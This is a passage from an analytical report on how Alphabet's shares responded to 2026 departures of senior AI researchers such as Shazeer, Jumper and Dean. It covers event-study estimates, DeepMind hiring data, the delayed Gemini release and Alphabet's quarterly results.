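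A star's absence can even help a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015) examined the fields of 452 life scientists who died early. Their collaborators published much less in those fields afterwards, but other researchers published 8.6% more, and these additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Something similar could happen inside a laboratory if a famous researcher's preferred approach had been taking most of the computing power. However, there is no evidence that Shazeer or Jumper held anyone back, and many of the new ideas in the academic case came from outsiders, who in industry could just as easily work for a competitor.

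### How did shares react to earlier moves in AI?

The largest share-price reaction on record before 2026 was probably Microsoft's. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman about half an hour before the American market closed. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and used OpenAI's models throughout its own products. Hur's *Microsoft stock hits all-time high after hiring former OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* reported that Microsoft's shares fell 1.7% that day. They rose 2.1% on Monday, to a record close of $377.44, after Microsoft said it would hire Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman.

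Fortune (2023) calculated at midday on Monday that Microsoft had gained $63 billion. At the close the gain was about $57 billion, based on Fortune's count of 7.429 billion shares. Most of that gain reversed Friday's loss of about $48 billion, so $57 billion is not a good estimate of Altman's worth. CNBC reported that the wider American market also rose on Monday. The Nasdaq Composite gained 1.1%, which leaves Microsoft an abnormal return of about one percentage point, or $28 billion. Over the two sessions together, Microsoft did slightly worse than the index.

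Investors were also reacting to much more than the value of one person's work. On Friday they had reason to fear that Microsoft's most important AI supplier was collapsing, and on Monday they learned that many of its staff might move to Microsoft. Altman returned to OpenAI later that week without having started his job at Microsoft, but Microsoft's shares ended the week close to Monday's record. If Monday's gain had been the value of employing Altman, the shares should have lost it when he went back.

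Apple's loss of Pang was more like Google's loss of Shazeer, since a competitor, Meta, hired away the head of the team that built Apple's AI models. The news came out after the market closed on Monday 7 July 2025. Apple's shares and the S&P 500 were both almost unchanged the next day, so the abnormal return was close to zero. Investors may have felt that Apple had little to lose, because it earned most of its money from devices and few of them thought its models were among the best.

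Pang could have been worth billions of dollars to Apple without his departure visibly moving its shares. The company was worth about $3 trillion, so even a loss of $3 billion, many times the reported pay offer, would have lowered the shares by only 0.1%, which ordinary daily variation would hide. The same is true of Alphabet, where a loss of $10 billion is about 0.2% of market value. If Shazeer's work was worth roughly what Google had paid for it, his departure could not have caused a visible fall in the shares unless investors also learned something worrying about Google.

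Shazeer's return to Google in 2024 should offer the best test. If losing him destroyed tens of billions of dollars in value, getting him back should have added some. A gain of $22 billion to $68 billion would have been 1% to 3% of Alphabet's market value of about $2 trillion at the time.

Google and Character.AI announced the deal on Friday 2 August 2024. The next trading day, Monday 5 August, was one of the worst of the year. Fear of an American recession and a sudden rise in the yen set off selling around the world, and the Nasdaq Composite fell 3.4%. That afternoon a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. Alphabet's shares fell about 4.5%, roughly a percentage point more than the index.

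Shazeer's return therefore produced no visible gain in Alphabet's shares, but the court ruling could easily have hidden one. Investors also had less reason to value him highly in 2024 than in 2026. They did not yet know how well he would work with the Gemini team after three years away, and they could have read the deal as an admission that Google needed outside help.

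## Did later events bear out the worry?

Investors who took the June resignations as bad news about Google expected more researchers to leave, Gemini to fall further behind and, eventually, Alphabet's business to suffer. More researchers did leave, including the two remaining leaders of Gemini, and Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its June release date. But Google's cloud business grew faster than before. In the autumn, the shares fell far below their June price, mainly because search advertising slowed and data centres cost so much.

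### Who left after Jumper?

Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on AlphaFold with Jumper, followed him to Anthropic shortly after he announced his move. Jumper may have encouraged them, but they may also have had their own reasons. Over the previous year, DeepMind had moved most of the main AlphaFold paper's authors to other work, including Gemini. By August, 13 of the paper's 29 named authors had left DeepMind.

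A better-known group resigned on Wednesday 5 August. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to found a start-up called Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. They wanted AI to carry out the whole research process, from choosing a question to judging the result. Dean and Ghemawat had together built much of the computing infrastructure that Google still runs on. Dean and Vinyals had led Gemini with Shazeer, so all three of its leaders resigned within seven weeks.

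Unlike Shazeer and Jumper, Dean's group did not join a competitor. *Google DeepMind高层变动* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, reports that Google invested in the group's start-up, Discovery Loop, and agreed to supply its cloud services, including the first year's computing power. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described the exit as friendly and said Dean wanted to "try something new", TIKR reported. Chief executives usually describe departures this way, but Google would have had little reason to fund the start-up if relations had broken down.

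Demis Hassabis gave up daily control of Google DeepMind on the same day. He became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over its management. Hassabis told staff that he was changing roles because artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches the full range of human abilities, was close. Alphabet did not explain why it made the two announcements together, according to Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* (2026).

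The June resignations probably did not cause this change. Hassabis had been considering it for at least a year, according to *诺奖得主卸任、AI元老出走，谷歌市值一日蒸发1800亿美元*, an article by 刘 and 吕 (2026) for the Chinese business news service Yicai. He had already passed much of the daily responsibility for Gemini to Kavukcuoglu.

It does support Kahn's view in June that science was becoming less important at DeepMind. Some people who had worked with Hassabis told Reuters that he often put science ahead of making money for Google. Senior managers at Google Cloud welcomed Kavukcuoglu's appointment, and a source there expected him to focus Gemini more on products. Shareholders could gain from that even if it drove some scientists away. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people hired before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and then had to build products for Google.

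### How did the shares react to Dean's exit?

Dean's resignation is a second, clearer test of how investors respond to such news because it was reported during trading. The Wall Street Journal reported it around midday, whereas Jumper's news came out while the New York market was closed. By 12:17 pm the shares had fallen as much as 5.4%, according to Investing.com's *Alphabet shares fall 5% as AI pioneer Jeff Dean exits* (2026).

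Briefing.com's *Alphabet slides amid chief scientist departure* (2026) gives prices for 12:25 pm, when the Class C shares were down 4.08% at $360.04. The table compares these prices with the Class A closing figures for 22 June, using the same event-study calculation as before.

| | 22 June, at the close | 5 August, at 12:25 pm |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | −4.99% | −4.08% |
| S&P 500 | −0.37% | +0.03% |
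| Nasdaq Composite | −1.32% | −0.37% |
| Meta | −2.32% | −0.79% |
| Abnormal return, S&P 500 (β = 1.22) | −4.54% | −4.11% |
| Abnormal return, Nasdaq Composite (β = 1) | −3.67% | −3.71% |

SpaceX shares were down 7.89% at the same time, which took about $5.5 billion, or 0.12%, off Alphabet's market value. Without that effect, Alphabet's abnormal return was between −3.6% and −4.0%, equivalent to a loss of $165 billion to $185 billion. A percentage fall of that size exceeds the roughly 3 points needed to rule out ordinary daily variation.

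Investors also showed less sign than in June of selling the big technology companies as a group. Meta was down by less than 1%, and the Dow Jones index, which includes Amazon and Microsoft, was up 0.8%. The August estimate is therefore more reliable than the June range of 1 to 3 points. It is also higher, which is plausible because Google was losing four famous engineers at once, two of them leaders of Gemini.

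The shares closed near their midday level. Huxiu puts the fall at 3.8%, or about $175 billion, while 刘 and 吕 put it at just over 4% and more than $180 billion. They may have used different classes of share. The news about Hassabis was probably out before trading ended, because RTTNews' *Google Revamps AI Leadership* (2026) carried it at 4:01 pm New York time. If so, investors do not seem to have treated his new role as further bad news.

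This reaction makes it more believable that the June resignations also moved the shares. It also suggests that investors worried about more than Google's rivals getting stronger, since Dean's group was joining neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. But investors had more reason to be nervous by August, because Gemini's flagship model was late and two prominent researchers had already left. The resignations in Dean's group might have had a smaller effect in early June.

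### Was Google losing researchers faster than before?

A few famous departures are a poor measure of how well a laboratory keeps its staff. In August 2026, Zeki Data, a British company that analyses information about technical workers, compiled a broader count, using public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies.

Google DeepMind was still hiring more of these people than it was losing, but the ratio had fallen from about 12 hires per departure in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

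The ratio of hires to departures can fall because a laboratory hires fewer people, even if no more people leave. If a laboratory hires 600 people one year and 100 the next, and loses 50 each year, its ratio falls from 12 to 1 to 2 to 1. Zeki's figures, as Nolan reports them, do not separate slower hiring from faster losses. The third quarter was also only about half over when Zeki compiled the data, so the latest ratio may be unusually uncertain.

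Of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, as Jumper did, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta's 21% is evidence against the theory that researchers left mainly to get shares before an IPO, because Meta has been publicly traded since 2012. Pay could still explain many of these moves, though, because Meta was offering a great deal of money.

Zeki also reported a net loss of expertise in large language models and multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text. These specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left and 15.6% of those who joined. But if two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost. Their share of the staff may have fallen while their number rose. The new arrivals may have been less experienced.

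The same data are some evidence against the idea that DeepMind was giving up on science, because they show it gaining ground in machine learning for science and in robotics. Its research and engineering staff had also grown by about 27% a year since 2022, compared with about 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic, which both started from a much smaller base. In 2022–23 DeepMind accounted for 49% of hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 it accounted for only 18.6%, partly because its competitors were hiring so many people.

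The count may also miss people who put little about their jobs online, and it leaves out managers and executives. Shazeer and Jumper were both vice presidents, so it may not include either of them. It also gives the loss of a Gemini leader the same weight as the loss of a junior engineer.

The pessimists were therefore right that more people would leave, but judging by Zeki's figures, the problem began before the June resignations. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, linked it to DeepMind's stricter rules on publishing research. The Financial Times had reported in April 2025 that some papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go, had also left earlier in 2026 to start a company. An investor who followed DeepMind closely would have known about much of this before Shazeer resigned.

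### Did Gemini fall behind?

Google had planned to release its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June, but on 5 August it was still unreleased, at least five weeks late. Huxiu reported that Google had postponed it several times. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, and the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and DeepSeek also released new models. By July, Gemini had dropped out of the top ten in rankings that emphasise programming and agentic tasks, according to 刘 and 吕. It fell partly because newer, better models overtook it.

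刘 and 吕 attribute Google's slowness to strict internal security reviews and long chains of approval, which resembles the complaints in the leaked memo attributed to Shazeer. Another possible explanation is that the model was not good enough to release, as insider rumours had suggested in June. Investors would care which was true, because a good model delayed by reviews could still sell well once released.

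Shazeer resigned about two weeks before the end of June, and the main decisions about the model's design and training must have come months earlier, while he was one of Gemini's leaders, so the loss of his work did not cause Google to miss its date. His departure may have disrupted the final preparations, but the delay fits better with the project already having problems that he knew about.

The delay should therefore have made investors somewhat more pessimistic. In the earlier invented example with a rival about to hold its IPO, one resignation raised the chance of a weak model from 20% to 29%. If a weak model is twice as likely as a strong one to miss its release date, the delay raises that chance to 45%. This is more than double the chance before the resignation, but a strong model is still slightly more likely than a weak one.

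Google's next generation of models did better. In August, Hassabis told staff that Google had made "great progress" on its models, including the unreleased Gemini 4. By early December, Gemini 4 was publicly available and was one of the three strongest public models, along with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but Google did not have a clear lead. In Artificial Analysis's ranking of 17 November, Fable 5.2 came first and Astra second, so no Google model ranked higher than third.

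At the end of the year, Google was still behind its two main rivals, as in June, but it had not dropped out of the competition. Alphabet's shares rose about 7% on 30 November, and the German article *Google holt im KI-Wettlauf auf* (2026) linked the rise to Google's progress in catching up.

However, Gemini 4 is weak evidence about whether Google could manage without Shazeer. Researchers usually test architecture ideas on small models first. The company then trains the full model, which can take months, then refines and tests it. Someone who works on architecture therefore contributes most at the beginning. Hassabis was already praising Gemini 4 seven weeks after Shazeer resigned, so its basic design probably dates from when Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals were in charge.

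If Gemini 4 is good, people who have left may therefore deserve some of the credit. Any damage from losing them would show most clearly in models that Google began designing after the summer of 2026, and many of those may not appear until 2027 or later. The same delay applies to OpenAI, which could hardly have built GPT-6.2 Astra around ideas that Shazeer brought only a few months earlier. Nobody will be able to compare later Gemini models with the ones Google would have built if he had stayed.

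### Did Alphabet's business suffer?

Alphabet's results for the second and third quarters do not show the decline in its AI business that pessimists feared. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and sells AI services to companies, grew faster in each quarter, but search advertising slowed.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud revenue | $20.0 billion | $24.8 billion | $30.7 billion |
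| Google Cloud growth over a year | 63% | 82% | 103% |
| Google Search growth over a year | 19% | 17% | 12% |
| Capital expenditure | $35.7 billion | $44.9 billion | $51.4 billion |

The second-quarter results, published in late July, beat analysts' expectations on nearly every line, according to Capital Brief (2026). Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reported that Google Cloud's profit margin widened to 36.2% in the third quarter, although some investors had feared it had peaked. The Gemini app reached 1 billion users, up from 750 million at the end of 2025. David Wagner of Aptus, who had played down the role of the resignations in June, now thought Alphabet could start taking the lead in AI from Microsoft, according to Huamani (2026), in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*.

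Cloud revenue is an imperfect measure of demand for Gemini, because Google also rents chips to Anthropic. If Anthropic's guaranteed minimum payments were spread evenly, they would come to about $4 billion a quarter. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue had grown by about $15.6 billion in a year, so Anthropic could account for roughly 25% of the increase. The true share could be higher or lower, because Anthropic was already a customer and its payments probably vary from year to year.

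Google also earned far less than its rivals from selling models and AI applications, according to 刘 and 吕. They cite estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that put annualized revenue in June at $62 billion for Anthropic and $43.5 billion for OpenAI, and say that most of Google's AI revenue came from renting out infrastructure. The results therefore support Morningstar's argument that Alphabet can profit from AI without having the best model, but they are weaker evidence that businesses prefer Gemini.

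The slowdown in Search was more worrying. It grew 12% in the third quarter, while analysts had expected 15%. Wagner said investors feared that AI was "cannibalizing the franchise", meaning that people were asking chatbots what they once would have asked Google. If so, a weaker Gemini could eventually cost Alphabet search revenue too. But Pichai said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, which suggests that Google was earning less from each search rather than losing users. In any case, the departures in June could not have had much effect on advertising sales between July and September.

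Alphabet's spending on data centres also kept rising. Its free cash flow was −$5.9 billion in the second quarter, the first negative quarter since it went public, and −$9.1 billion in the third. S&P Global (2026) reported that free cash flow fell by 74.1% in the second quarter, which would have left it above zero, so that figure may cover a longer period. Long-term debt had risen from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion in a year, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 365 Points on Alphabet's Rare Double Miss*.

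### The share price from July to December

The shares fell about 7% on Thursday 23 July, more than on 22 June, after Alphabet raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026 from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. Its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said the increase was mainly because new capacity was arriving sooner to meet growing demand, Webull reported. The whole market sold off that day because of rising oil prices and the war with Iran, according to The Information, but Alphabet was among the worst performers.

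In this later fall, investors sold even though the increase came with excellent results. They were evidently very sensitive to the cost of AI, which makes it more likely that the same worry contributed to the fall on 22 June.

| Date (2026) | Alphabet share price | Change since 18 June |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | $368.03 | – |
| 22 June | $349.68 | −5% |
| 4 August | $375.36 (Class C) | At least +2% |
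| 5 August | About $362 | −2% |
| 28 October | About $323 | −12% |
| 29 October | About $282 | −23% |
| November low | $238.05 | −35% |
| About 1 December | About $274 | −26% |

By 4 August at the latest, six weeks after the fall, the shares were back above $368.03, their last close before Jumper's announcement. The Class C shares closed at $375.36 that day, and Class A usually costs slightly more. The S&P 500 had risen 3.1% since 18 June, so Alphabet had roughly kept pace with the market. Investors may have decided that they had overreacted, or they may still have thought the resignations hurt Alphabet, but by less than the strong second-quarter results helped it.

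The recovery did not last. Dean's exit took the price back to about $362 on 5 August, and by 28 October it was down to around $323. Alphabet published its third-quarter results that evening, and the next day its Class A shares fell 12.6%, their worst day since they began trading more than twenty years earlier, according to the Associated Press's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). The S&P 500 lost only 0.3%, and four out of five of its stocks rose, so almost all of the fall was specific to Alphabet.

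Miller (2026), in *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*, put the loss at nearly $500 billion, which matches the fall in the shares at the close. Gerut had reported that a drop of over 11% in evening trading erased more than $280 billion, but a drop of that size would have erased about $430 billion.

Analysts blamed the results rather than the loss of researchers. Alphabet had missed expectations for both revenue and earnings for the first time since the end of 2022. It earned $2.12 a share after an $8.7 billion paper loss on its investments, which the analyst Luke Lango attributed to its SpaceX stake. Without that loss, it would have earned $2.67 a share, still below the roughly $3 analysts had expected. Ygal Arounian of Wedbush thought the slowdown in Search outweighed everything else in the report, but he still recommended the shares.

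The price kept falling in November and reached $238.05. The German article *Alphabet-Aktie +15%* (2026) reports that it had recovered around 15% by about 1 December, which implies a price near $274. At that price, Alphabet was worth over $1 trillion less than on 18 June.

An investor who sold at the close on 22 June would have avoided a further loss of more than a fifth by December, but the departures explain only a small part of that loss. If the departures lowered the share price by 1 to 3 percentage points in June and about 4 in August, and neither effect was reversed, they took $17 to $26 off the price. The shares were $94 below their 18 June close at the start of December, so at least 70% of that decline had other causes.
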